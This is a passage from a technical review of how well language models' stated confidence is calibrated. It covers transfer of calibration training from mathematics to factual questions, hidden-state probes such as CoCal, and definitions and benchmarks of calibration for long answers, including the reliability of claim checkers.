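Five of the rows above have Brier scores over 0.25, which is worse than always saying 50%: Wu's method, both RLCR results on SimpleQA, and both results for Qwen2.5-7B. After training, Wu and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.459 on SimpleQA, slightly worse than the roughly 0.44 it would have had by always saying 50%. But its AUROC rose with training from 0.561 to 0.704, whereas always saying 50% would give an AUROC of 0.5.

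CALIBER does better on these checks. Its 7-billion-parameter model got 78% of the held-out mathematics problems right, so a natural baseline is to state 78% confidence on every question. On TriviaQA, where the model got 63% right, this baseline would have a calibration error of 0.15, while CALIBER's was 0.082. The RLCR version of the same model had an error of 0.161, slightly worse than a constant set to its own mathematics accuracy. But its Brier score was better than that constant's, so its confidence had transferred some useful information that the calibration error doesn't show.

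On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, nearly all of CALIBER's improvement for the smaller model seems to come from lower confidence. The model's calibration error fell from 0.419 to 0.093, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585. The model got 38% of the questions right, and stating 38% confidence every time would have given a slightly better Brier score than CALIBER's (0.236 versus 0.246).

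Lee and Lee ran a more direct check on Qwen2.5-7B. They randomly shuffled the confidence values that RL-ARC had produced among the answers. This preserves the average and spread of the values but removes any link between each value and its original answer. The results below are averages over six tests outside mathematics, three on facts and three on other reasoning.

| Confidence values | Calibration error | Brier score |
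|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RL-ARC, shuffled | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RL-ARC | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Lee and Lee correctly conclude that the gain doesn't come solely from a flatter spread of confidence, since the original values did better than the shuffled ones. But about nine-tenths of the reduction in calibration error (0.31 of 0.34) remained after shuffling, so for this model, most of the gain didn't require knowing which answers were right.

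Their tests of the reward's separate parts fit this interpretation. When they kept only the penalty for confident reasoning behind wrong answers, calibration error outside mathematics was 0.15, the lowest of any version, and AUROC was 0.53, the same as in the untrained model. When they kept only the part that applies to right answers, AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.55, but calibration error was 0.21.

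The results for Qwen2.5-7B may be unusually weak. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC raised AUROC on the same six tests from 0.65 to 0.69, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.55. Some of the benefit of a calibration reward may therefore come from preventing damage that training for accuracy alone would cause. Wu's method was less successful in Lee and Lee's rerun on this model, where calibration error fell from 0.34 to 0.31 but AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.60.

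The best evidence that training does more than lower confidence comes from CALIBER's larger model, whose AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.597 to 0.857. Subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence percentage would have left the AUROC unchanged. RLCR and other methods in the same study produced similar gains, so the effect doesn't depend on asking for confidence twice.

Since a model can't learn which trivia it knows from mathematics problems, the training must have led it to express information that it already had but that its stated percentages didn't reflect. Training on unrelated data can therefore produce a large gain, but the gain is probably limited, because the training can't supply information about facts that the model lacks.

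The knowledge the model already had may be about which questions are hard for language models in general. In Moran and Whiting's study, models largely shared a ranking of general-knowledge questions by difficulty. A high AUROC can't show whether a model's confidence reflects this shared ranking or its own memory. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether the model's confidence predicts its own errors better than it predicts those of an equally accurate model, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK).

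### Reading confidence from inside the model

A model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token, can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence percentage doesn't reflect. Some researchers therefore train a separate predictor, often called a probe, on these states. Probes require access to the hidden states, so outsiders can't use them with most commercial models.

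Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, built such a predictor, called CoCal, while Qwen3-8B was being trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model trained on about 40,000 problems and was rewarded only for right answers. CoCal, a small four-layer network, took the model's final-layer hidden states for each response as input and learned to predict whether the answer was right. It learned by reducing the squared error directly, without a reward, and it didn't alter the model. RLCR, which trains accuracy and confidence in the same network, was 9.9 percentage points less accurate on mathematics.

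Ni and colleagues then applied CoCal to five sets of factual questions. They compared it with RLCR and with a predictor of the same design that they trained on fresh answers from the finished model.

| Method, Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, facts | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, not trained | 0.339 | 0.612 | 0.723 | 0.612 |
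| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.354 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| Predictor trained afterwards | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 0.726 |
| Answer frequency, ten samples | 0.129 | 0.322 | 0.904 | 0.739 |

CoCal's calibration error was essentially the same on facts as on mathematics. The CoCal model got 64% of the mathematics answers right, and always stating 64% confidence would have given an average error of 0.33 on the factual tests. RLCR's error on the factual tests was 0.354, worse than the 0.24 it would have had by always stating a confidence based on its own accuracy. RLCR had seemed as well calibrated as CoCal on mathematics, so the mathematics results did not indicate that the two would differ on facts.

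CoCal's discrimination (AUROC) fell from 0.896 to 0.726. Unusually, calibration carried over better than discrimination. CoCal also discriminated no better than answer frequency, which needs no training and had an AUROC of 0.739 on facts. However, answer frequency was much too high on facts as a measure of confidence, and it requires ten responses to every question, while CoCal adds less than a millisecond to a single response.

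The table combines two versions of each predictor, because Ni and colleagues highlight the calibration error of one and the AUROC of the other. The AUROC figures come from predictors trained to give 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones. The calibration errors come from predictors whose target for a right answer was the model's success rate on that question. This target builds in some underconfidence. If the model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the six right answers get a target of 0.6 and the four wrong ones get 0, so the average target is 0.36 although 60% of the answers are right. This bias could happen to help on new tests where the model would otherwise be overconfident. It doesn't seem to be the main reason for CoCal's success, since on three of the factual tests the two versions had similar average errors, 0.07 with the biased target and 0.08 with the plain one.

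### A negative result for probes

Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, from July 2026, reported a much less encouraging result. Kale trained predictors on the hidden states of five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before the models had answered, and tested them across factual recall, logic and mathematics. One kind of predictor learned directly from whether the model's answers were right. The other, which Kale calls distilled, learned to imitate a predictor that had seen those answers.

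The table gives average calibration errors over the five models after training on 500 examples.

| Where the predictor was tested | Direct predictor | Distilled predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Different dataset, same domain | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Different domain | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Moving from one trivia set to another, or from one mathematics set to another, raised the error moderately. Moving between domains roughly doubled it, and adding training examples didn't consistently help. Kale concludes that these signals don't form a universal representation of confidence that works across recall, logic and mathematics.

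Between domains, the predictor's probabilities have larger errors than always saying 50% would. Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a dataset, so always saying 50% would have an error of at most 0.15. An error of about 0.6 is possible only if many of the predictions are close to 0% or 100% and wrong. One would expect this if hidden states on a new kind of task lie far outside the range on which the predictor was trained.

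Kale reports only calibration error for transfer between domains, so it is unclear whether the confidence scores also failed to rank correct answers above wrong ones. On arithmetic, P(IK) was poorly calibrated but still ranked well, with an AUROC of 0.928, and the same could be true here. If so, a simple correction to the predicted percentages would recover much of their value.

CoCal and Kale's predictors also differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. CoCal used the hidden states of completed answers and was trained on far more responses, collected while the model was still improving. Ni and colleagues think this variety helped because a model makes more informative mistakes early in training. In their comparison, a predictor trained only on the finished model's answers transferred less well, which supports this explanation. Kale's figures also average over all pairs of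 domains. Training on mathematics might work fairly well for facts while training on logic fails for both, and the average would not show the difference.

### Correcting confidence after training

Another approach, which takes less compute, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its raw confidence using a curve fitted on a set of test questions. Like temperature scaling, this normally can't improve discrimination. A curve fitted on mathematics will help on factual questions only if the model is miscalibrated in much the same way on both.

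*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that such corrections often transfer in only one direction between sets of math problems. It did not test transfer between math and factual questions. Corrections that are unreliable between two sets of math problems seem unlikely to be dependable across a larger change of task. The study also found that one common method of fitting the curve often needed as few as 50 examples. If someone can check 50 answers on the new task, fitting a new curve there is probably safer than reusing an old one.

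More elaborate predictors can also lose their discrimination. Lee and Lee trained an external predictor to judge the answers that Qwen2.5-7B, already fully trained, gave to mathematics problems. The predictor's AUROC was 0.72 on mathematics and 0.51 on the six other tests, hardly better than chance. With Qwen3-8B, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.57. Calibration error rose only slightly in both cases, from about 0.2 to 0.24, so anyone who measured it alone would think the predictor had transferred successfully.

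### From facts to reasoning in recent models

Calibration training that carries over from mathematics to facts may not carry over in the other direction. Anyone who wanted to use the large supply of short factual questions to calibrate a model's reasoning would need evidence that it does. Of the recent studies, Lee and Lee's comes closest to providing that evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and tested it on arithmetic and on factual questions. The model was given the documents during training, so it practiced reading and combining facts more than recalling them.

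Averaged over the new tests, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.16 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.57. The Brier score after training was 0.25, the same as a constant confidence of 50% would score. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions raised calibration error to 0.60, so the calibration reward prevented a good deal of overconfidence. But the averages combine arithmetic with factual questions, so they don't show how much of the small gain in AUROC came from arithmetic.

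## What calibration means for a long answer

Suppose a model writes a short biography of an engineer containing ten claims. Eight are true, but the birth year is wrong and the engineer never won the prize mentioned. The biography as a whole is neither right nor wrong, so it can't be scored with the calibration measures used for short answers, which require each answer to be marked as one or the other.

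If a biography counts as right only when every claim in it is true, a calibrated model would have to give almost every long text a confidence near zero, whether the text was likely to contain two errors or twenty. For example, if each claim independently has an 80% chance of being true, a ten-claim biography has an 11% chance of being flawless, and a 40-claim one has a chance of about 0.01%. Counting a biography as right when at least 80% of its claims are true hides errors, because one with two false claims out of ten would get the same mark as a flawless one.

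Researchers have proposed three ways to define calibration for a long answer, which apply it to an overall score, to each claim, or to the answers that a reader takes from the text.

### Confidence in an overall score

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that "80% confident" is ambiguous for a long answer. It could mean an 80% chance that the whole answer is right, or certainty that the answer is 80% right. They avoid the ambiguity by spreading the model's confidence over a range of possible scores. If the score is the share of true claims, the engineer's biography scores 0.8. The model might have put 10% on a score of 0.6, 60% on 0.8 and 30% on 1. It is calibrated if

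Pr(*Y* = *s* | *h*(*A*, *s*) = *q*) = *q* for every score *s* and probability *q*,

where *Y* is the score that answer *A* receives and *h*(*A*, *s*) is the probability that the model gives to score *s*. So of all the answers to which the model gives a 60% chance of scoring 0.8, 60% should score 0.8. The error for one score, ECE(*s*), is the average gap between the model's probability and the actual frequency. The total weights each score by how often it occurs:

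ECE-M = Σ<sub>s</sub> Pr(*Y* = *s*) × ECE(*s*).

Huang and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities either by having it grade its own answer many times and counting the grades, or by sampling more answers and measuring how similar each was to the original. They tested five models that are now several generations old. On ASQA, a set of factual questions, similarity worked better, with an average error of 0.18 against 0.29 for self-grading. On news summaries, self-grading worked better, with an average error of 0.15 against 0.65 for similarity.

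This definition suits qualities such as clarity and relevance, which belong to the whole text, and GPT-4 did most of the grading with such qualities in mind. But the measure treats each score separately, so a model that is certain of a perfect score gets the same error whether its answers actually score 0.8 or 0. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between expected and actual scores. Even a perfect forecast of 0.8 does not help the reader of the engineer's biography find the two false claims.

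### Confidence in each claim

The most common replacement gives every claim its own confidence. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, call a model calibrated at this level if, for each claim *c*<sub>i</sub>,

Pr(*y*<sub>i</sub> = 1 | *f*(*c*<sub>i</sub>) = *β*) = *β* for every *β* between 0 and 1,

where *f*(*c*<sub>i</sub>) is the confidence in the claim and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This is the definition for short answers with claims in place of answers, and the calibration error likewise covers the claims from all the responses together.

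The same study also measures calibration for whole responses, by comparing the average confidence in a response's claims with the share of those claims that are true. The two measures of calibration can disagree completely. The table shows three ways of assigning confidence to the engineer's biography, assuming that many other biographies follow the same pattern.

| Confidence in the ten claims | Average confidence | Error, whole responses | Error, claims | AUROC, claims | Brier score, claims |
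|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every claim | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 75% for the eight true claims, 100% for the two false ones | 80% | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% for five true claims, 60% for the other three true ones and the two false ones | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

All three look perfectly calibrated when judged on whole responses. In the second row, the model is 25 points underconfident about each of the eight true claims and 100 points overconfident about each of the two false ones, so the errors cancel in the average. A reader who used that model's confidence to choose what to check would start with the true claims.

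Pooling claims from many responses can also hide a model's inability to tell which claims within a response are true, because the model can score well by recognizing which responses are more reliable. For example, a second biography, of a more obscure person, might have only three true claims out of ten. If the model gives 80% to every claim about the engineer and 30% to every claim about the other person, it is perfectly calibrated over all 20 claims, and the AUROC is 0.75. Within each biography, though, the AUROC is 0.5, because every claim gets the same confidence.

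Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, measured both kinds of discrimination on more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Their benchmark, SALT, consists of tasks with long answers that a program can compute exactly, such as the product of two matrices or the output of code. It treats each entry as a separate unit. Within a single answer, the AUROC for many models was between 0.45 and 0.7, so confidence often identified wrong entries little better than chance. Confidence separated right from wrong better for whole lines, such as matrix rows, than for single entries.

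Reasoning before answering improved calibration on SALT but lowered the AUROC by 23%. Calibration improved because accuracy rose, as in much of the research on short answers. SALT contains no biographies, so its figures may not apply to factual prose. Its advantage is that nobody has to judge whether a claim is true.

### Extracting claims and checking them

For ordinary text, someone has to decide what the claims are and which are true. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical definition of a claim as a single assertion that evidence can settle and that makes sense without the rest of the text. "It opened in 1958" doesn't meet the last condition until someone replaces "it" with the name of the bridge.

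FActScore, released in 2023, made this approach standard for biographies. A language model splits the text into short factual statements, and an automatic checker tests whether Wikipedia supports each one. The score is the share of supported statements, so the engineer's biography would ideally get 80%.

LongFact (2024) extended the approach to 1,140 questions on 38 topics. Its checker, SAFE, extracts the statements, rewrites vague references such as "it", removes statements irrelevant to the question and runs several web searches on each remaining statement. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could settle, so it skips advice and opinions.

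To measure calibration, researchers also need a confidence for each claim. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, set out one of the earliest full procedures:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims from a paragraph.
2. GPT-3.5 finds the passage that each claim came from.
3. The confidence in the claim is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in that passage, (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>L</sub>)<sup>1/L</sup>.
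4. GPT-4 judges whether passages from Wikipedia support the claim.

The geometric mean stops long passages from getting low confidence just because they contain more tokens. But the confidence still depends on wording, as it does for short answers. Two claims from one sentence can also get the same confidence.

Their benchmark, CAT, combines five sets of questions with short or one-sentence answers and three tasks whose answers contain many claims. Llama 2 7B had a calibration error of 0.112 on TriviaQA and 0.171 on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google users. Its error was 0.169 on claims in biographies and 0.045 on claims in encyclopedia-style descriptions. Claims in long answers were therefore not always worse calibrated than short answers. However, the tasks covered different facts, and only testing the same facts in both short and long answers can separate the effect of length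 from the effect of subject. Within the LLaMA family, larger models were better calibrated on the short answers but not necessarily on the long ones.

Temperature scaling, which usually helps on short questions, raised the error on biographies from 0.169 to 0.246. Liu and colleagues' own method adds a single layer trained to raise the probability of right answers and lower that of wrong ones. It reduced the error on biographies only slightly, from 0.169 to 0.166, but reduced the error on questions whose answer is a list from 0.290 to 0.096.

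### How reliable the checkers are

Recent audits have found substantial errors at both stages. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reported that two runs of VeriScore on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. For *VeriFact* (2025), annotators corrected 1,168 extracted facts, many of them incomplete, and added those the extractor had missed. The researchers chose responses in which SAFE's extraction often had such faults, so their data can't show how common the faults are.

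Extraction affects measured accuracy even if the checking is perfect. If an extractor splits one true claim about the engineer into three, the biography has ten true claims out of twelve, or 83%. If it instead splits one of the false claims into three false ones, accuracy is 67%. Measured calibration changes too, although the text and the model's confidence are the same.

The results of fact-checking depend heavily on the evidence used. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared the checkers with people who could search the whole internet. On 786 facts from biographies, FActScore agreed with the people 70% of the time and SAFE 84%. Much of FActScore's disagreement came from gaps in Wikipedia's coverage. Amatya and colleagues found that replacing web search with the subject's Wikipedia article lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points. If confidence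 stays the same, a drop of that size can make the same model look badly overconfident instead of well calibrated.

Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted. On the claims they agreed on, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were right, but only 65% of its rejections were. At those rates, if VeriScore accepts half of a set of claims, 66% of the set is actually supported (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.35). A model with an average confidence of 66% would then look 16 points overconfident even though its average was exactly right. This correction is rough because the two researchers agreed on only 78% of the claims.

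Other checkers err in the opposite direction. In a small audit of *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore, about 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong, and in 76% of those errors the checker accepted a claim that the evidence didn't support. A checker like this makes an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is.

### What checking errors do to calibration

The effect of these errors is simple to calculate if they don't depend on the model's confidence. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a share *m* of the true claims and wrongly accepts a share *w* of the false ones. Among claims to which a perfectly calibrated model gives confidence *c*, the checker will accept

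*c*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *c*)*w*.

With *m* and *w* both at 10%, claims at 90% confidence appear to be right 82% of the time, and those at 10% confidence appear to be right 18% of the time. If half of the claims are at each level, the measured calibration error is 0.08 instead of zero, and the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.82. The checker's errors alone make the model seem overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 10%.

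Real checkers' errors probably do depend on the model's confidence. When a true claim is about an obscure person, the checker is more likely to find no evidence for it, and the model is more likely to have low confidence in it. The checker then marks the claim as false, which makes the low confidence look justified and raises the AUROC. A language model used as a checker may also make the same common errors as the model it is checking. If many websites repeat a wrong birth year for the engineer, the biographer may state it with high confidence and the checker may accept it. Amit and colleagues cite research from 2025 showing that such shared biases can change which confidence method appears best, so they built SALT from tasks with computed answers.

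### Why whole responses look better calibrated

Zhang and colleagues tested seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, all from 2024 or earlier. The models wrote biographies of 500 people, answered the LongFact questions and described 7,917 people, places and things that chatbot users had asked about. GPT-4o extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search.

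The researchers compared several measures of confidence. For answer frequency, they sampled 20 more responses and counted how many supported the claim. For P(True), they showed the model each claim with its topic. They also asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The table gives calibration errors on the biographies for the smallest model in each family.

| Model | Confidence | Error, claims | Error, whole biographies |
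|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Answer frequency | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3 8B | P(True) | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Mistral 7B | Answer frequency | 0.137 | 0.085 |
| Mistral 7B | P(True) | 0.248 | 0.083 |
| Mistral 7B | Rating | 0.445 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2 7B | Answer frequency | 0.109 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2 7B | P(True) | 0.265 | 0.148 |
| Qwen2 7B | Rating | 0.415 | 0.407 |

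The error was larger for claims than for whole responses in every row, and in 41 of the study's 45 combinations of these three models, five kinds of confidence and three datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models that appear well calibrated on whole responses are poorly calibrated on claims.

Much of this difference comes from the kind of cancellation shown in the earlier example. Mistral's P(True) has an error of 0.083 on whole biographies, so its average confidence there is within about 8 points of its accuracy. Most of its error of 0.248 on claims must therefore come from overconfidence on some claims and underconfidence on others, which offset each other within a biography. The two errors for the ratings are almost equal because the models were overconfident nearly throughout, so little cancels. The gap between the columns therefore reflects how much overconfidence and underconfidence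 are mixed, and doesn't show that claims are harder for models to judge than whole responses.

Even the best method had an error of about 0.10 on biographies, while Zhang and colleagues consider an error near 0.01 a sign of good calibration. Some of that error may come from noise in the labels. When they checked 30 samples by hand, 6.4% had an extraction or checking error. If all of those errors marked true claims as false, even claims that deserved 100% confidence would be labeled true only about 94% of the time.

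In their whole-response results, averaging the confidence in separate claims also worked better than asking the model about the full text at once. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, asking for P(True) once for the whole text gave an error of 0.451. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because "Is this biography true?" is not a question about the share of true claims. "No" is a correct answer for the engineer's biography, which contains errors, but the study compares the model's near-zero confidence with a score of 0.8.

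### When other samples don't mention a claim

Answer frequency is harder to define for claims in a long answer than for short answers. Every sampled reply to "In what year was she born?" gives a year, but most sampled biographies of the engineer may leave out a teaching job. Suppose 4 of 20 other samples mention the job and none contradicts it. The confidence is 20% if samples that omit the job count against the claim, and 100% if they are ignored.

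Counting a sample as disagreeing with any claim it doesn't mention worked much better. Among the three smallest models, the errors on biographies were 0.10 to 0.14 with this method and 0.37 to 0.42 without it. This is probably because a model invents different details in each sample, so the other samples usually omit an invented detail rather than contradict it. However, the method also gives low confidence to true but minor facts, because it partly measures how likely the model is to mention a fact and not only how confident the model is in it.

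The choice of method also affects how much calibration appears to improve with model size. With answer frequency, Llama 3's error on biographies was 0.100 at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. With ratings, it fell from 0.268 at 8 billion to 0.106 at 70 billion. Liu and colleagues found that larger models were no better calibrated on long text, but they used token probabilities, so their finding may not hold for other kinds of confidence. When researchers combined answer frequency with ratings and tuned the combination on separate data, the 8-billion-parameter model's error fell to 0.041.

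### Confidence from the beginning to the end of a response

Zhang and colleagues divided each response's claims into five parts by position. P(True) and ratings fell as the response went on, whereas older research that used token probabilities had found that confidence rose. Answer frequency was lowest in the middle, probably because models tend to open and close with general statements that recur in most samples, such as that a person made a great contribution to the field.

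Falling confidence alone doesn't show whether calibration gets better or worse, because accuracy may fall too. Amit and colleagues measured calibration at different positions in an answer. On SALT, models were more accurate early in an answer than late. The calibration error of their average token probabilities rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to more than 0.5 near the end. When the researchers replaced each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level on other answers, the error no longer grew and was much lower through most of the answer. This correction requires checked answers from the same model on the same task.

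The scoring rule probably exaggerates the increase. SALT compares the generated units with the right answer position by position, so if a model skips one letter in a long sequence, every later letter is out of place and may count as wrong. Confidence in those letters can reasonably remain high, since each may be the right continuation of what the model has written. Amit and colleagues found that a more flexible alignment changed the results on some tasks, but they kept the strict rule because they considered it more realistic. A biography has no fixed order, so this problem wouldn't arise there.

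An error in a long answer can also make later errors more likely. On a task that requires replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, researchers changed some of a model's earlier letters and had it generate the next one again. Making right letters wrong lowered the chance of a right continuation by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting wrong letters raised it by 12. Each letter's partner depends only on that letter, so the later errors weren't calculated from the earlier ones. In a biography, however, one fact can depend on another. A model that has written the wrong birth year for the engineer may then give a matching wrong age at graduation, and its confidence in the age may be high because the two agree.

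### Calibration for a reader

The third definition judges a text by what a reader can learn from it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, imagine a person who reads a text *z* and later faces a related question *x*. Relying on the text, the reader gives a probability *f*(*x*, *z*)<sub>y</sub> to each possible answer *y*. In the simplest version of their definition, the text's author is calibrated if

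Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *f*(*x*, *z*)<sub>ŷ</sub> = *β*) = *β* for every *β*,

where *Y* is the right answer and *ŷ* is the answer that the reader considers most likely. When readers put 70% on their top answer, it should be right 70% of the time.

The engineer's biography states everything as plain fact. A reader who trusts it completely and is asked about each of its ten claims will answer with 100% confidence every time and get eight right, for a calibration error of 0.20. If the text had said the birth year was only 50% likely to be 1932, the reader could have been less sure of it. The measured error also depends on what readers want to know. For someone interested only in the birth year and the prize, which are both wrong, the error would be 1.

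This definition doesn't require splitting the text into claims, and it allows ordinary phrases such as "I am fairly sure". It also connects calibration to decisions. A doctor who reads that one diagnosis is 60% likely and another 40% can weigh the treatments accordingly, which a single confident diagnosis would not allow.

### Training a model to write for such a reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two steps, using TriviaQA questions that they had turned into requests for a paragraph. In the first step, the model wrote many paragraphs for each request, and Claude 2 merged them into one that stated how likely each claim was, based on how often it had appeared. This step trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly, and so to state in words how often it gives each answer.

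The second step was reinforcement learning. A simulated reader, built from two smaller trained models, listed the answers that a paragraph gave to the original question and assigned each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, with a penalty if the probabilities didn't add up to 1. If the paragraph leads the reader to put 70% on the right answer, the reward is −0.36. If a confident wrong statement leads the reader to put 1% on the right answer, it is −4.6. Over many questions, the model gets the highest reward by conveying the actual chance that each answer is right.

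The researchers tested the trained model on held-out trivia, *Jeopardy!* questions, science exam questions (SciQ), biomedical questions written by experts (BioASQ) and biographies. A language model stood in for the reader on the questions. For the biographies, Claude 2 extracted the claims, converted phrases such as "I am confident" into percentages and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The comparison model had similar training for accuracy but didn't express confidence. The table's last column, which is not from the study, shows the error if every answer or claim had 65% confidence, the trained model's accuracy on TriviaQA.

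| Test | Accuracy after both steps | Error, no confidence expressed | Error after step one | Error after both steps | Error, constant 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 | 0 |
| *Jeopardy!* | 66% | 0.359 | 0.162 | 0.088 | 0.01 |
| SciQ | 57% | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 | 0.08 |
| BioASQ | 39% | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 | 0.26 |
| Biographies | 47% | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.18 |

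Both steps lowered the error on every test, including those on subjects and a type of text that were new to the model. With human readers on TriviaQA, the error was 0.116, against 0.404 for the comparison model, so the result doesn't depend on the simulated reader.

However, the comparison model is easy to beat. Its error almost exactly equals its share of wrong answers, as one would expect if readers believed everything it wrote. A constant confidence of 65% does better than the trained model on every test. On the new subjects, the trained model's confidence fell much less than its accuracy, as usually happens when questions get harder.

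Constant confidence can't distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones, so Band and colleagues plotted accuracy at each level of confidence to check that their model's confidence was more informative. In the plots, confidence varied widely and accuracy rose with it, even in the biographies. But their main results give no AUROC or Brier score, so it is hard to say how much useful information carried over from trivia.

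A model can also improve its score by becoming vague. In the biographies, 47% of the trained model's claims were true, against 40% of the comparison model's, and Band and colleagues attribute the difference to less precise claims. If the engineer's biography mentioned "several awards" instead of naming a prize, a false claim might become true, but the reader would learn less. Hedged text is also harder to check. In one sample about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, who was born in South Africa, the model wrote, "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland." An extractor could treat that sentence as one false claim, two claims at 50% each, or no claim, and each choice would give a different calibration error.

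Later methods attach numbers to claims more directly. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes LoVeC, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to add a confidence score to each statement it writes. The same paper warns that a model can be well calibrated and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. A biography that marks the engineer's prize as 10% likely is calibrated about the prize, but most readers would prefer that the biography left it out. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) presents CURE, a method that trains a model to list its claims with a confidence for each while it reasons, so that it can drop the doubtful ones before it answers.

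## The same facts asked alone and inside a long answer

Two benchmarks from 2025 test each fact twice, once alone and once within a longer request, to separate the effect of an answer's form from that of its subject. They record whether a model gets the fact right and whether it expresses doubt, but not its numerical confidence. They can show how well a correct answer to a short question predicts a correct statement of the same fact in a long answer. The strength of that relationship limits how well confidence in the short answer could carry over.

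### How often the two answers agree

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) presents SLAQ, a benchmark of 3,000 facts on 600 topics, half of them from much-viewed Wikipedia pages and half from little-viewed ones. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions on each topic and one long request covering the same five points, and the researchers checked them by hand. For the Punic Wars, two of the points are when the first war took place and what Hannibal famously crossed Italy with (elephants). Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered each short question in a sentence and, separately, the whole long request. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every fact.

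Nearly every model got 73 to 78% of the facts either right in both forms or wrong in both. The study concludes that this degree of consistency is an intrinsic property of modern language models. But two wrong answers count as agreement even when they differ, so a weak model can score high on consistency by getting many facts wrong in both forms.

The study also reports a signed score, which adds 1 for each fact that is right in both forms, subtracts 1 for each fact that is wrong in both, and averages over all facts. This score always equals the accuracy on short questions plus the accuracy in long answers, minus 1. It ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, which means that the models' average accuracy across the two forms ranged from about 50% down to about 25%. The researchers take the negative values as evidence of systematic failure, but a negative value means only that a model's average accuracy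 was below 50%.

These averages help to interpret the agreement figure. If a model's answers in the two forms were unrelated, they would still agree 50% of the time at 50% accuracy and 63% of the time at 25% accuracy. Agreement of about 75% is much more impressive for the more accurate model. The table works out what it implies for two such models, assuming that each is five points more accurate on short questions. (All but the two smallest models in the study did better on short questions.)

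| | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 25% |
| Right in both forms | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Wrong in both forms | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Right only when asked alone | 15% | 15% |
| Right only in the long answer | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of being right in the long answer if right when asked alone | 71% | 45% |

Suppose someone knew for certain which short answers were right and gave the same facts 100% confidence in the long answers. For the more accurate model, 29% of the facts given 100% confidence would be wrong in the long answers. No method that measures confidence in the short answer alone could avoid this, because those short answers were right.

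The true limit is probably less severe, because the grader made mistakes. It agreed with a human on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the facts in long ones. If its errors are independent, about 12% of facts would get conflicting grades even with a perfectly consistent model. Correcting for this raises an agreement of 75% to about 83%.

To see why models get some facts right only when asked alone or only inside a long answer, ul Islam and colleagues switched off parts of four small Qwen models, one part at a time, and measured which parts mattered for producing the right answer. The parts that mattered were more similar across the two forms for facts that a model got right in both than for facts it got right in only one. Using this similarity to predict which group a fact belonged to was correct in about 76% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it can't be used to measure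 confidence, because computing it requires the right answer and both responses.

### Why accuracy falls from the first fact to the fifth

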